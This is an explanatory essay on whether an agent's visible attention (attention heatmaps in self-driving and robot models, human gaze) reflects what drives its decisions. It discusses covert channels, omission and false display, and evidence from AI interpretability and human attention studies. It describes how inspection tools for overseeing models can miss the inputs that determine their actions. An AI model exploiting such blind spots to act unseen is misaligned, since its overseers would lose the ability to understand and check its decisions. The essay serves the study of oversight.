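# Can an agent's visible attention be trusted when information may flow through covert channels?

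## What visible attention shows and what it would take to trust it

Visible attention is the part of an agent's information intake that an observer can inspect. In a person it is mostly gaze. In a neural network it is usually a set of attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each part of the input counts in an average the network computes. Engineers draw these weights as a heatmap over the image. Some newer agents are built on vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. These agents request crops of a picture before they answer, and an observer can inspect the crops. People treat gaze, attention weights and crops as evidence of why an agent acted as it did. This evidence is weaker when more information reaches the decision by other routes.

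Suppose a self-driving car approaches a junction. Its camera image contains a red traffic light, a car ahead with its brake lights on, a pedestrian and some trees. The attention map has one bright spot, on the traffic light, and the car brakes. A passenger who sees the map on a screen will conclude that the car braked for the light. That conclusion is right only if the car would have driven on had the light been green and everything else the same, and if nothing outside the bright spot, such as the speed reading or the brake lights ahead, caused it to brake. The map alone doesn't show whether either condition holds.

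Maps of this kind are about a decade old. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from camera video and drew its attention weights over a grid of 10 by 20 cells. Many robot controllers today are vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction into movements. *VLA-Trace* (2026) describes a simple way to make maps for these models, which is to average the attention each image patch receives from the positions where the model computes its action, then project the averages onto the image.

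### Bottlenecks and covert channels

The passenger's conclusion would be much safer if the attention map described a bottleneck, a narrow stage that all task information is supposed to pass through. In *Attentional Bottleneck*, Kim and Bansal (2020) built a driving network at Waymo around this idea. The network weights the features of the scene by attention and pools them into a single vector, which the module that plans the car's motion reads. But when they forced the road layout through the vector as well, either the attention map became diffuse or the driving got worse. So they gave the planning module a second branch with direct access to dense inputs such as lane geometry. The attention map therefore covers only one of the two routes by which information reaches the planner.

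A route like that second branch is a covert channel. The term comes from *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The program might leak the data by writing a file or encoding a few bits in the bill. It might also vary how heavily it loads the machine, so that another program running at the same time can read a message from the slowdowns. Lampson calls only the last of these covert, reserving the word for channels "not intended for information transfer at all".

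The missing intention in that phrase is the channel designer's, since nobody built system load to carry messages. Lampson's program may well be malicious, but the definition does not require it, and malice is mostly irrelevant to attention. Training strengthens whatever connections lower the error, so if a speed reading predicts braking better than the camera does, the decision will come to depend on the speed reading without any intent to hide it.

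For attention, a covert channel is any route by which information reaches a decision without appearing in the visible attention, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition is broader than Lampson's, since he would have counted the Waymo side branch, a documented input, as a legitimate channel. He was also concerned with data getting out of a program, whereas the concern here is information getting into a decision without an observer seeing it. People have such routes too, since they can attend to a place without looking at it.

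### Omission and false display

An attention map can leave out information the agent used (omission) or show attention to something the agent did not use (false display). The two are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but the traffic-light case distinguishes them.

Suppose the heatmap's bright spot is on the traffic light, and the car would have driven on if the light had been green. Suppose also that the car brakes this early only because its speed input reads 60 km/h. A heatmap over a camera image can't show a speed reading, so the map is accurate in what it shows and its only error is omission. Now suppose the map has bright spots on both the traffic light and the brake lights of the vehicle ahead, and the car would have braked for that vehicle whatever the traffic light showed. The map includes everything the network used, but the spot on the traffic light doesn't belong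 there, so its only error is false display. If the map highlights only the traffic light while the car brakes for the vehicle ahead, it makes both errors, and the passenger sees the same screen as if the map were right.

Omission through the speed input occurs in a published driving planner, VAD, which receives camera images together with the car's own motion data. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) fed VAD blank images. Its detection of other vehicles and of the road collapsed, yet the planned path hardly got worse. When they set the speed input to 100 metres per second, the planned path became absurd. A small network that received only the car's motion data and a driving command, with no images, deviated from the human driver's path by 0.35 m on average, against 0.37 m for VAD. This is partly because 73.9% of the test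 data, a public set of recorded drives called nuScenes, is driving straight on. The result therefore reflects a weakness in the benchmark at least as much as in the planner. Either way, no heatmap over the camera images could have shown the input that determined the path.

Kim and Canny measured false display directly. They grouped the bright areas of their steering network's attention map into blobs, blacked out each blob in the image, and checked whether the steering prediction suffered. In one set of driving videos 62% of the blobs made no real difference, and in another 58%. Kim and Canny reasonably explain that the attention stage has to pass on every area that might matter, such as the roadside bushes where signs tend to stand, and a later stage picks out what does matter. This suggests the count somewhat overstates false display, since blacking out a bush shows only that this bush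 did not affect the steering, not that a stop sign in the same spot would have had no effect.

### How a network computes its attention weights

A transformer, the design behind most current models, cuts its input into tokens (words, or patches of an image) and keeps a vector of numbers for each. When one position gathers information from the others, the network computes a query vector $q$ for that position, and for every token $j$ a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The key serves for matching and the value is the content the token contributes. In the standard form, as *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) sets it out, the weight on token $j$ and the resulting output are

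$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The left-hand formula is a softmax: it turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors.

A three-token example shows how attention works. The tokens are a patch with the red light, a patch with the car ahead, and a patch of sky, and their scores after the division are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each value vector has two entries, evidence of a red light and evidence of an obstacle, so the light has (1, 0), the car (0, 1) and the sky (0, 0). The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (0, 0) = (0.67, 0.24). The heatmap is brightest at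 the light, and at this point it fairly represents the information that has reached the output.

The network adds the output to what the position already held, rather than replacing it. Each position therefore carries a vector that is the sum of its original input and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, and the input at a position also reaches the final output along a direct path that crosses no attention layer.

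Suppose the stream in the example already contained (0, 2), obstacle evidence from earlier layers, so that after the addition it contains (0.67, 2.24). Suppose also that the car brakes when the two entries sum to more than 1.5. They sum to 2.91, so it brakes. Without the light's contribution the sum is 2.24 and the car still brakes, but without the older content the sum is 0.91 and the car drives on. Two thirds of the attention weight was on a token that made no difference to the decision, and this layer's map does not show the earlier evidence that did. Averaging the maps of all the layers does not straightforwardly fix this, because the layers mix tokens as they go and value vectors differ in size.

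Changing a model's residual stream can improve a robot arm's performance without any direct edit to the attention map. *STAR* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on trained vision-language-action models. In the last third of the layers, it replaced each addition to the residual stream with a running average of that addition and the ones before it, without retraining the models. Task success rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points. The attention weights in later layers may also have changed, because the altered stream feeds into them, but the intervention itself was on the residual stream, which an attention heatmap does not show.

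The formula also ignores position. If the patch with the light and the patch with the car trade places, the output is still (0.67, 0.24), because the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. A network like that could not tell a signal over its own lane from one over the next. Transformers match on content alone, so, as *Convolution, attention and structure embedding* (2019) points out, the designer has to add any information about position to the content itself, a step known as positional encoding. Kim and Bansal had the same problem when they summed their attended features into one vector, and they fixed it by attaching sine and cosine values of each location's coordinates before the sum. Each token then carries both what is at a location and where that location is. A bright spot on the traffic light is therefore equally compatible with a network that uses the light's colour and one that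 uses only the presence of a signal at that height, which means a junction is near.

### The standard of proof

An attention map is faithful if changing what it shows changes the agent's decision and changing what it leaves out does not. Showing content that doesn't affect the decision is called false display, and leaving out content that does is called omission. Interventions test for both failures by changing one input or internal quantity, holding the rest fixed, and observing what the agent does.

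This is a demanding standard, and a good deal of the published support for attention maps does not meet it. Much of that support rests on the maps looking plausible. Kim and Bansal write that their maps provide "plausible visual evidence" of what triggered a behaviour, highlighting stop signs or vehicles ahead when the car slows. A viewer who finds this convincing has compared the map with how a human would drive, but a network can place weight where a human would look and still decide on other grounds. In some of their failure cases, the map did not highlight the oncoming lanes at an intersection, and they could not say whether the driving model had neglected those lanes or had used them without the map showing it. They also removed vehicles from the scene, or switched lights between red and green, and the map moved to other cues. These interventions show how the map responds, but the standard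 concerns the driving model's decision.

Written explanations are open to the same doubt. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) used a scene in which a car accelerates through a green light, and inserted different rationales into the reasoning text of two driving models. The predicted paths overlapped whichever rationale was inserted. This is a single scene, but a plausibility check would pass a readable rationale even if it had no effect on the steering.

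An attention map that correlates with an agent's behavior is better evidence than one that merely looks plausible, but it still doesn't show what the network relied on. A map might brighten on the traffic light whenever the car brakes, across thousands of frames. Red lights, slowing cars and braking occur together in traffic, so this pattern would appear whichever of them the network relied on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an extreme example, in which a network trained to imitate a driver sees a dashboard lamp that comes on when the driver brakes, and learns to brake when the lamp is on. The lamp is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it predicts braking almost perfectly. The paper reproduced the effect by printing the player's previous move on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the network with this extra clue predicted an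 expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored worse when it played. Observation alone cannot show whether a network brakes for the lamp or for a pedestrian, but switching the lamp on by hand can. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes such confusions as a persistent hazard of imitation learning with no general solution, and includes among them driving policies that learn from their speed input that a stopped car stays stopped.

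In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared attention weights with an interventional score, which they compute by blurring random parts of a robot's camera images and recording how much its action changes. They then altered the background in 1,000 episodes and measured how closely changes in each kind of map tracked changes in the robot's actions. Depending on the alteration, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for the interventional score and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention weights. The interventional score's lead is partly built in, since the score is itself a measure of action changes. That doesn't affect the figures for attention, which mean that shifts in the attention map account for between a quarter and two fifths of the variation in what the robot did. The interventional score is also much slower to compute, taking 5.18 seconds per decision, while the robot's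 controller needs 0.079 seconds to act.

Interventions can also mislead. If a tester covers a traffic light with a black rectangle, the network may react to the unfamiliar rectangle rather than to the missing light. *What Do They See?* (Panda, Maia and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an image generator to remove single objects from 210 street scenes and fill in believable background, then reran Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1 on each edited picture. Removing a red light moved the end of the planned path by 2.24 m on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.67 m. (The researchers could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights.) So traffic lights causally affect this model's planned path, which no heatmap could have established. But a scene may contain several reasons to stop, such as a pedestrian on the crossing and two separate red signals, and if one is removed, the others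 may still be enough to make the model stop. If removing a single object changes nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't use it, and the tester has to remove the redundant cues together.

Content that an attention map leaves out is harder to test than content it shows, because someone can alter each of the few bright regions in turn, but the list of things not on the map has no obvious end. Panda and colleagues examined the token through which Alpamayo's vision-language part hands over to the part that draws the path, where a bottleneck would be expected. For about 17% of the removed objects, the path shifted substantially even though that token barely changed. They conclude that the token is "not a universal bottleneck", although their measurements would also fit a path-drawing stage that hugely amplifies tiny differences in the token. Lampson had met the same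 problem with computer programs in 1973. To confine a program, someone must list and block every channel, and there is probably no rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

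## How people take in what their eyes are not on

In people, the covert channel that researchers have studied most is the part of the visual field away from where the eyes point. Only about two degrees in the centre of the field fall on the fovea, the part of the retina that gives sharp vision, and an eye tracker estimates where the fovea points. Overt attention means attending to something by moving the eyes to it, and covert attention means attending to a place the eyes are not on. *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search* (MacInnes, Jóhannesson and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Hermann von Helmholtz demonstrated covert attention on himself in the nineteenth century. He sat in a darkened room with his eyes fixed on a pinhole of light, directed his attention to a region off to one side, and lit the room with a flash. He could recognise letters in that region,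 while letters elsewhere were a blur.

### Posner's cueing experiments

Helmholtz relied on his own impressions, but the psychologist Michael Posner measured the effect with reaction times, using a design he published in 1980 that laboratories still use. *The reliability paradox* describes a version in which a participant looks at the centre of a screen with a box on either side. An arrow in the centre points to one of the boxes, and 300 to 600 milliseconds later an X appears in one of them. The participant keeps looking at the centre and presses the space bar on seeing the X. The arrow is right on 80% of trials, and participants know this. They respond faster when the X appears where the arrow pointed.

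Posner and his colleagues also included neutral trials, in which the cue gives no hint about the side. The review *Visual attention* (2026) credits them with seeing that this baseline separates the benefit of attending to the right place from the delay caused by attending to the wrong one. If someone takes 300 ms to respond after a neutral cue, 275 ms after a correct arrow and 340 ms after a wrong one, the benefit is 25 ms and the delay is 40 ms. The delay is important because an arrow that only made people more alert would speed up their responses on both sides.

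The eyes are in the same place whether the arrow is right or wrong, so the gaze record is the same too. No analysis of that record could show which box the person favoured, although favouring it changed what they did. An observer who equates gaze with attention therefore misses the attention the person gave to that box.

People may rarely hold their eyes still while attending to something elsewhere. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) quotes the reading researcher Keith Rayner, who held that gaze and attention mostly coincide, or that attention has moved ahead to where the eyes are about to land. If so, a gaze record shows the right places, only a fraction of a second late. But people can also keep covert attention on one area for longer. In *Unequal allocation of overt and covert attention in Multiple Object Tracking* (Hadjipanayi, Shimi and colleagues,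 2022), participants followed eight moving discs, four in each half of the screen, and then reported the direction in which one of them had been heading. When they knew that the question would more often concern one half, they tracked the discs there better, even with their eyes fixed on the centre. The advantage was larger when they could move their eyes, so covert attention seems to be useful but less effective than looking.

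### One fixation, two rows of digits

Attention can also select between two things that are both under the eyes. In *Dissociating Attention and Eye Movements in a Quantitative Analysis of Attention Allocation*, Heyman, Montemayor and Grisanzio (2017) flashed two rows of three digits, one above the other, typically for about 160 ms. Participants then had to pick, from a list of seven numbers, the one that was the sum of the digits in one of the rows. In one condition the gap between the rows was 0.32 degrees, so the whole display was about one degree across and fitted on the fovea. Heyman and colleagues set the exposure for each person so that it was long enough to add up one row if the person knew in advance which one, but too short to add up both.

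When participants looked at a given area of the screen, they answered correctly about the top row on some trials and about the bottom row on others. On any one trial, they took in only the row they attended to, and did no better on the other row than guessing among the seven numbers. The gaze record couldn't show which row they had taken in. When the rows were 15 degrees apart, gaze became informative again, because areas that were good for seeing one row were bad for seeing the other.

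The experiment had only eight people in each condition. In the narrow condition, the overlap between the areas that served the two rows was not statistically significant, partly because nearly everyone looked near the middle, which left few areas to compare. Heyman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have failed to use both rows because of memory or arithmetic rather than vision. Either way, an observer sees a gaze that covers both rows and an answer that depends on only one. People also miss much larger things they are looking straight at. Participants were still about 80% correct with their eyes up to roughly five degrees away from the row they needed, so they could do sums on digits they weren't looking at.

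### Reading through a moving window

Reading experiments measure more exactly how far around the gaze people take in information. In the 1970s George McConkie and Keith Rayner introduced the moving-window method, in which a computer tracks the reader's eyes and shows normal text only in a window around the letter they are on. It replaces the rest, usually with x's. The window moves with the eyes, fast enough that readers experience the two as perfectly synchronised, according to *Reading Direction and the Central Perceptual Span in Urdu and English*. The experimenter tries wider and wider windows until people read as well as they do with the whole text in view. The smallest window that allows this is the perceptual span.

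*Enhanced near‑foveal sensitivity in older Chinese readers* (2026) reports, from McConkie and Rayner's work, that the span for skilled adult readers of English runs from four letters left of the fixated letter to 15 letters right. If a reader's eyes were on the "o" of "stopped" in the sentence "the car stopped at the red light", a display that replaced every letter outside that span with an x would show "xxx xxr stopped at the red xxxxx". The reader would be hardly slower than with the full sentence. The gaze record would contain only the word "stopped", but the reader would have information from at least three more words.

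*Linked linear mixed models* attributes the span's asymmetry to attention, which readers direct mainly towards the text that comes next. Poor eyesight away from the fovea cannot explain the asymmetry, since sharpness falls off on both sides. *Visuospatial, oculomotor, and executive reading skills evolve in elementary school* notes that the asymmetry reverses in Hebrew and Arabic, which run from right to left. The span seems to cover only the current line, although the experiments behind that finding altered the lines below and not the lines above.

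Because readers do some of the work on a word while their eyes are still on the previous one, the time their eyes spend on a word is a poor measure of how much work they did on it. Researchers test this preview effect with the boundary method, in which a computer replaces one word with another while the reader's eyes are moving to it. Readers spend longer on the new word if the preview was wrong. Readers also skip words, especially short and predictable ones. Someone may jump from "stopped" to "red" and still know that "at the" came between them, though both words would appear unread in a gaze record.

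Correcting for this by assuming that every reader takes in 20 letters per fixation would be a mistake. Some of the information from the edge of the span may be only the length of the next word, which helps the reader plan where to look. Readers also differ a great deal, so two people whose eyes stop on the same letters can take in quite different amounts of text. *Correlational analysis of distinct contributions and overlaps* (2026) applied the moving-window method to 30 people and found an average span of 8.9 letters, with individual values from 2 to 18.

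The moving window can also make gaze close to the only channel. If the window is narrow, x's hide all the letters outside it, so whatever the reader learns about the text must have come from where they looked. This external bottleneck makes the gaze record far more trustworthy, but it also makes people worse at reading. With four letters visible to the left and three to the right, the 30 readers made more and longer fixations and moved their eyes in shorter jumps. Kim and Bansal found a similar trade-off with the bottleneck in their driving network.

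A window of practical size also leaves room for covert attention inside it. MacInnes and colleagues had students search a grid of 24 symbols through a window that followed their gaze. The window was five or nine degrees wide, and even the smaller one could have held Heyman's two rows of digits several times over. Searches took around 2.6 seconds, and the wider window shortened them by only about 0.09 seconds. In other trials the students moved the window with a mouse, which let them look at one place and uncover another. They did this to some extent, but it made them about a third of a second slower. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which people had to spot a change between two pictures, found the opposite. Whether people gain from separating gaze and attention therefore appears to depend on the task.

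### Options people are not looking at

When people choose between two things, they tend to pick the one they looked at last. Marketing researchers and economists therefore often treat gaze as a record of what a person is weighing. In *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases*, Eum, Dolbier and Rangel (2023) measured how much an option influences the choice while the person is looking at the other one. Fifty adults who had not eaten for two hours rated 60 snacks and then chose between pairs of them. In half of the trials, both snacks stayed on the screen. In the other half, each snack appeared only while the person was looking at its box.

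When people had rated two snacks equally and could see both, they were 2.5 times as likely to choose the left one if they looked at it last as they were if they looked at the right one last. When the snack they were not looking at disappeared, the ratio rose to 5. Seeing the other snack from the corner of the eye thus roughly halved the bias toward the snack they looked at last.

Eum and colleagues also fitted a standard model of such choices, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The average rate at which evidence builds up in favour of the left snack is

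$$\mu = d\,(V_L - \theta V_R) \text{ when looking left}, \qquad \mu = d\,(\theta V_L - V_R) \text{ when looking right}$$

where $V_L$ and $V_R$ are the ratings of the two snacks and $d$ sets the overall speed. The number $\theta$ is the weight of the snack the person is not looking at. If it is 1, gaze makes no difference, and if it is 0, the other snack counts for nothing. The estimate was 0.52 with both snacks visible and 0.29 with the other one hidden. Suppose the left snack has a rating of 3 and the right one a rating of 4. While the person looks at the left one, evidence builds up in its favour at a rate of $d$ × (3 − 0.52 × 4), or 0.92$d$, even though it is the worse snack. With the right one hidden, the rate is 1.84$d$, using the same $d$ for simplicity.

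The evidence for the halving is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Eum and colleagues split their participants into an exploratory group and a confirmatory group. The weight fell from 0.54 to 0.38 in the first and from 0.51 to 0.20 in the second, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Another measure of bias did not change. In both conditions, an extra second spent looking at one snack rather than the other raised the chance of choosing it by about 24 percentage points. People also chose about equally well, picking the snack they had rated higher 86.5% of the time with both visible and 87.6% with one hidden. They took about half a second longer when one was hidden, which suggests they made up for the missing view by looking for longer.

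People still gave the other snack some weight when it was hidden, presumably because they remembered it. A display that shows each item only when a person looks directly at it therefore controls what the person sees at that moment, but not what they already know.

Li, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Covert attention is flexibly allocated in value-guided choice*, measured covert attention more directly. Their 31 participants chose between two patches of coloured dots, whose value depended on the mix of colours, while a third patch was irrelevant to the choice. Shortly after a participant looked at a patch, letters flashed at all three places for 150 ms, and after choosing, the participant reported any letters they had seen. Participants detected letters at the other relevant patch more often than at the irrelevant one, especially when the other relevant patch was the more valuable of the two.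 The bias against the patch they weren't looking at was also smaller when they had detected the letter there.

This last result is a correlation, and the causation could run either way. Someone who already leans towards a patch may be more likely to notice a letter on it and to choose it. A follow-up, *Bidirectional links between covert attention and value-guided choice* (2026), concludes that value draws covert attention and that covert attention, competing with gaze, in turn alters the choice. People also seem to use covert attention outside such displays. In *Covert attention leads to fast and accurate decision making* (2023), Perkovic, Schoemann and colleagues reanalysed four published studies and found that most participants evaluated some of the information without looking at it, particularly when it was easy to identify.

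The last look may also match the choice partly because people look at the snack they have already chosen. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, reanalysed several sets of snack choices. If gaze multiplied a snack's value, as in the formula above, the last look would matter more when both snacks were highly rated, but it did not. A model in which people first decide, then look at the winner and press the key, reproduced the last-look effect, though it did not fully account for the link between choice and total looking time. The 2.5-fold and 5-fold figures may therefore partly measure where people look after deciding. The difference between them is better evidence about peripheral vision, since the same people made both sets of choices.

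### Reading covert attention from tiny eye movements

Even when people try to keep their eyes still, they make microsaccades, involuntary jumps, usually of less than one degree, that occur once or twice a second. If these jumps pointed towards whatever a person was covertly attending to, a good eye tracker could reveal covert attention. According to the review *Microsaccades reflect attention shifts* (2024), the first experiment to test this found that between 170 and 340 ms after a cue, microsaccades tended to go towards the cued place, and that this tendency correlated with better performance there.

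Microsaccades tend on average to go towards the side a person is attending to, but they are a much weaker guide to where someone is attending at a given moment. Liu, Nobre and van Ede (2022), in *Functional but not obligatory link between microsaccades and neural modulation*, had people memorise two tilted bars, one on each side of the screen, and then cued them to recall one. The first microsaccade went towards the remembered side in 44% of trials and away from it in 22%, and the eye tracker detected none in 34%. An observer who guessed the side from the microsaccade, and guessed at random when none was detected, would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random on every trial.

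The method may be slightly more accurate than that figure suggests. Liu and colleagues also recorded the 8–12 Hz brain rhythm over the back of the head, which weakens on the side opposite to the attended place. It weakened less when the microsaccade went the wrong way, so some of those people may at first have attended to the wrong bar. But it weakened as much in trials without a microsaccade as in trials with one in the right direction, so attention had moved without a microsaccade to show it. *Microsaccades as a marker not a cause for attention-related modulation* (Yu, Herman and colleagues, 2022) investigated the same question in monkeys. *All eyes on attention* (Benedetto and Poletti, 2022) concludes from that work that eye movements are neither necessary nor sufficient to explain the effects of covert attention in the brain.

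In some conditions, the signal largely disappears. *Do microsaccades track shifting but not sustaining covert attention?* (van Ede, 2023) discusses an experiment in which Willett and Mayo cued monkeys before each block of about 50 trials to indicate which of two objects was more likely to change. Performance and brain activity both showed that the monkeys attended to that object, but their microsaccades showed little or no bias towards it. Van Ede suggests that microsaccades accompany a shift of attention and stop being informative once attention has settled. If he is right, an observer watching microsaccades could sometimes tell when a driver's attention moves to the pavement, but not whether it is still there two seconds later.

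The direction of microsaccades is ambiguous as well. *No supplementary evidence of attention to a spatial cue* notes that they tend to go towards the cued side when people follow a cue deliberately, such as an arrow, and away from it when the cue captures attention automatically. An observer would therefore need to know what prompted a shift of attention to infer its direction. Microsaccades are useful to researchers, who control the cue and average over hundreds of trials, but they can't show for certain what a person attended to on one occasion.

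### Gaze under observation

In all of these experiments, people had no particular reason to conceal where they were attending. Outside the laboratory they often do, because other people can see their eyes. Wong and Stephen (2019), in *Eye tracker as an implied social presence*, recorded the gaze of people watching videos. Participants who believed they were not being recorded looked more at the chests and waists of the people on screen than those who knew they were. Holleman and colleagues (2020), in *Implying social interaction and its influence on gaze behavior to the eyes*, describe a study in which Gobel and colleagues told participants that the people in a set of video clips would later watch webcam recordings of them. Participants then looked less at the eyes of people they believed to be of high rank, but no less at the eyes of people they believed to be of low rank. In such settings,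 people use their gaze partly to communicate with whoever is watching, so observing it changes where they look.

These experiments recorded only gaze, so they don't establish whether people who look away from a face are still attending to the person. *Effects of emotional content on social inhibition of gaze* tried to separate the two possibilities by comparing an actor who was present in person with the same kind of scene on video. Participants looked directly at the actor 5.0 times on average in person and 16.3 times on video. The researchers counted looks in the actor's direction that stopped short of the actor as covert attention, and these were also less frequent in person (6.1) than on video (16.1).

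This measure records only eye movements, even when it counts looks that land near someone, so it would miss a person who stared at the opposite wall while attending to the actor throughout. The result therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that people withdrew their attention along with their gaze. A better test would be to flash letters briefly beside the actor, like those Li, Chan and colleagues used with their patches, because people could report the letters only if they had taken in something from that place.

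## How people look at things without taking them in

An observer needs reports of this kind even for things a person looks at directly, because people can look straight at an object and later say they saw nothing. If they made no use of the object, the gaze record contains a false display of attention. But fixating, processing and reporting an object are separate. Someone fixates an object when their eyes point at it, processes it when information from it affects what they do later, and reports it when they say it was there. Eye trackers measure fixation and questionnaires measure reporting. Trust in visible attention depends mostly on processing, which researchers have to infer.

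### Radiologists and the gorilla

In a 1999 experiment, people watched a video and counted how often a team passed a basketball. About half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people miss a fully visible but unexpected object while attending to something else.

In *The invisible gorilla strikes again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) recorded radiologists' gaze as they searched chest CT images for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. Twenty-four radiologists searched five sets of images, the last of which contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty missed the gorilla, although more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. All 25 participants without medical training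 also missed it.

The radiologists who looked at the gorilla and missed it may well have been checking that patch of lung for nodules, and may have correctly decided that it had none. An observer could rightly infer from the gaze record that they examined this part of the scan, but would be wrong to infer that they would have spotted anything odd there.

Later studies with other images found that people miss gorillas at similar rates. In one that Hults and colleagues review, 51 chiropractic students viewed 20 X-ray images, three of which contained a gorilla, and no more than 10 students reported any given gorilla. In another, 699 anaesthesiologists and trainees answered an online survey about five simulated patients. The last patient's chest X-ray had a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart, and only 34 people (4.9%) mentioned it. Both studies counted reports, so they don't show how many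 people looked at the gorilla. For the last case, the survey only invited comments, so some people may have seen the gorilla without mentioning it.

Radiologists may be right to ignore a gorilla, which has no medical meaning, so *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) used a real abnormality. Fifty radiologists marked lung nodules in a series of chest scans, the last of which also showed a breast tumour 9.1 cm across. Thirty-three of them missed the tumour. In a separate group of 30 radiologists, who received the same scan with a list of possible abnormalities to tick, only one missed it, so the tumour was easy to see for anyone looking for it.

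Some of those 33 misses were probably failures to look. The tumour lay outside the chest wall, where someone searching for lung nodules has little reason to look, and only 15 of the 50 radiologists missed the swollen lymph nodes inside the wall. Radiologists who found the tumour had looked at it somewhat longer, but Williams and colleagues consider the evidence for this too weak to rely on. They also used only one scan with a tumour.

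Experts' gaze does not seem to be a much more reliable sign of what they have noticed than anyone else's. In *Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?*, Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues (2022) pooled 14 studies with 1,153 participants and found that 56% of experts missed the unexpected object, compared with 62% of novices. The difference could easily be chance. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a large gorilla in a fingerprint, and professional fingerprint analysts missed it more often than novices did. They suggest that this is a sign of skill, because experts have learned to filter out whatever doesn't help them match prints.

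### Changes that people look at and miss

People also miss changes in things they are looking at if a brief interruption hides the change as it happens. This is called change blindness. In *Implicit processing during change blindness revealed with mouse-contingent and gaze-contingent displays* (2018), Chetverikov, Kuvaldina and colleagues showed people a grid of 25 invented traffic signs for 250 ms, then a blank screen for 83 ms, then the same grid with one sign altered in colour, orientation or symbol. The two versions kept alternating. In one experiment, 24 people saw the grid through a window that followed their gaze. In another, 32 people moved the window with a mouse.

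A trial counted as a miss if the person kept their gaze (or the mouse cursor) near the changing sign long enough for both versions to appear, then moved it away without reporting a change. This happened on 19% of trials with the gaze window and 18% with the mouse. Earlier studies that Chetverikov and colleagues cite found such misses on around 40% of trials.

The definition of a look was generous. The gaze could land anywhere within 2.5 degrees of the sign's centre, which reaches to the edge of the neighbouring signs, and each version had to be on the screen for only a single frame. Some of the misses may therefore have been glances that were too short or slightly off target.

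Another possible explanation is that people looked at the sign while their covert attention was elsewhere. The researchers expected the gaze window to reduce misses by making it harder to attend to places people weren't looking at. It made people slower to find the change (10.4 seconds on average, against 8.0 with the mouse), but they missed just as many changes. This is some evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because the window was about 22 degrees wide and left plenty of room for covert attention.

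Chetverikov and colleagues also tested whether people process changes they do not report. They compared trials where people missed a change with trials where nothing changed and the computer picked an arbitrary sign as the supposed target. People looked at the changing sign sooner than at the arbitrary one, and for about 90 ms less. The researchers conclude that the change attracted attention without reaching awareness.

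This conclusion is open to doubt because of how the trials were selected. When there is a change, a long search or look often ends with the person finding it, so the trial doesn't count as a miss. The remaining misses will tend to have short searches and looks, even if nobody processed the change unconsciously. Other signs of processing were less consistent. For example, people's pupils were wider before they missed a change than when there was no change, but this difference was significant only in the mouse experiment.

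### What people take in without reporting it

Experiments that ask people about the thing they have just denied noticing give better evidence of unreported processing. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, did this in five online experiments with more than 25,000 people. In the first, a cross flashed on the screen for 200 ms and participants judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared to one side at the same time as the cross. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% of participants said no. The researchers then told participants that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had said no, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

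A "no" can also mean that someone saw something but wasn't sure enough to say so. Signal detection theory separates this caution from the ability to tell whether something is there. If $H$ is the share of people who say yes when there was an extra object, and $F$ is the share who say yes when there was none, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The first quantity, $d'$, measures sensitivity and is 0 for someone who can't tell the difference. The second, $c$, measures caution and is positive when people lean towards saying no. In the largest experiment, $H$ was 0.71 and $F$ was 0.073, with $z$ values of 0.55 and −1.45. That gives a $d'$ of 2.0 and a $c$ of 0.45, so people could detect the object fairly well but were reluctant to say they had.

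People who said they had noticed nothing still had a little information about what had appeared. In that same experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. Among the 2,339 who said they had noticed nothing, $d'$ was 0.12 for the shape's colour and 0.23 for its form. Someone with no bias towards either answer would be right about 52% of the time on colour and 55% on form. The 2,339 did no better than chance at saying which side of the screen the shape had been on.

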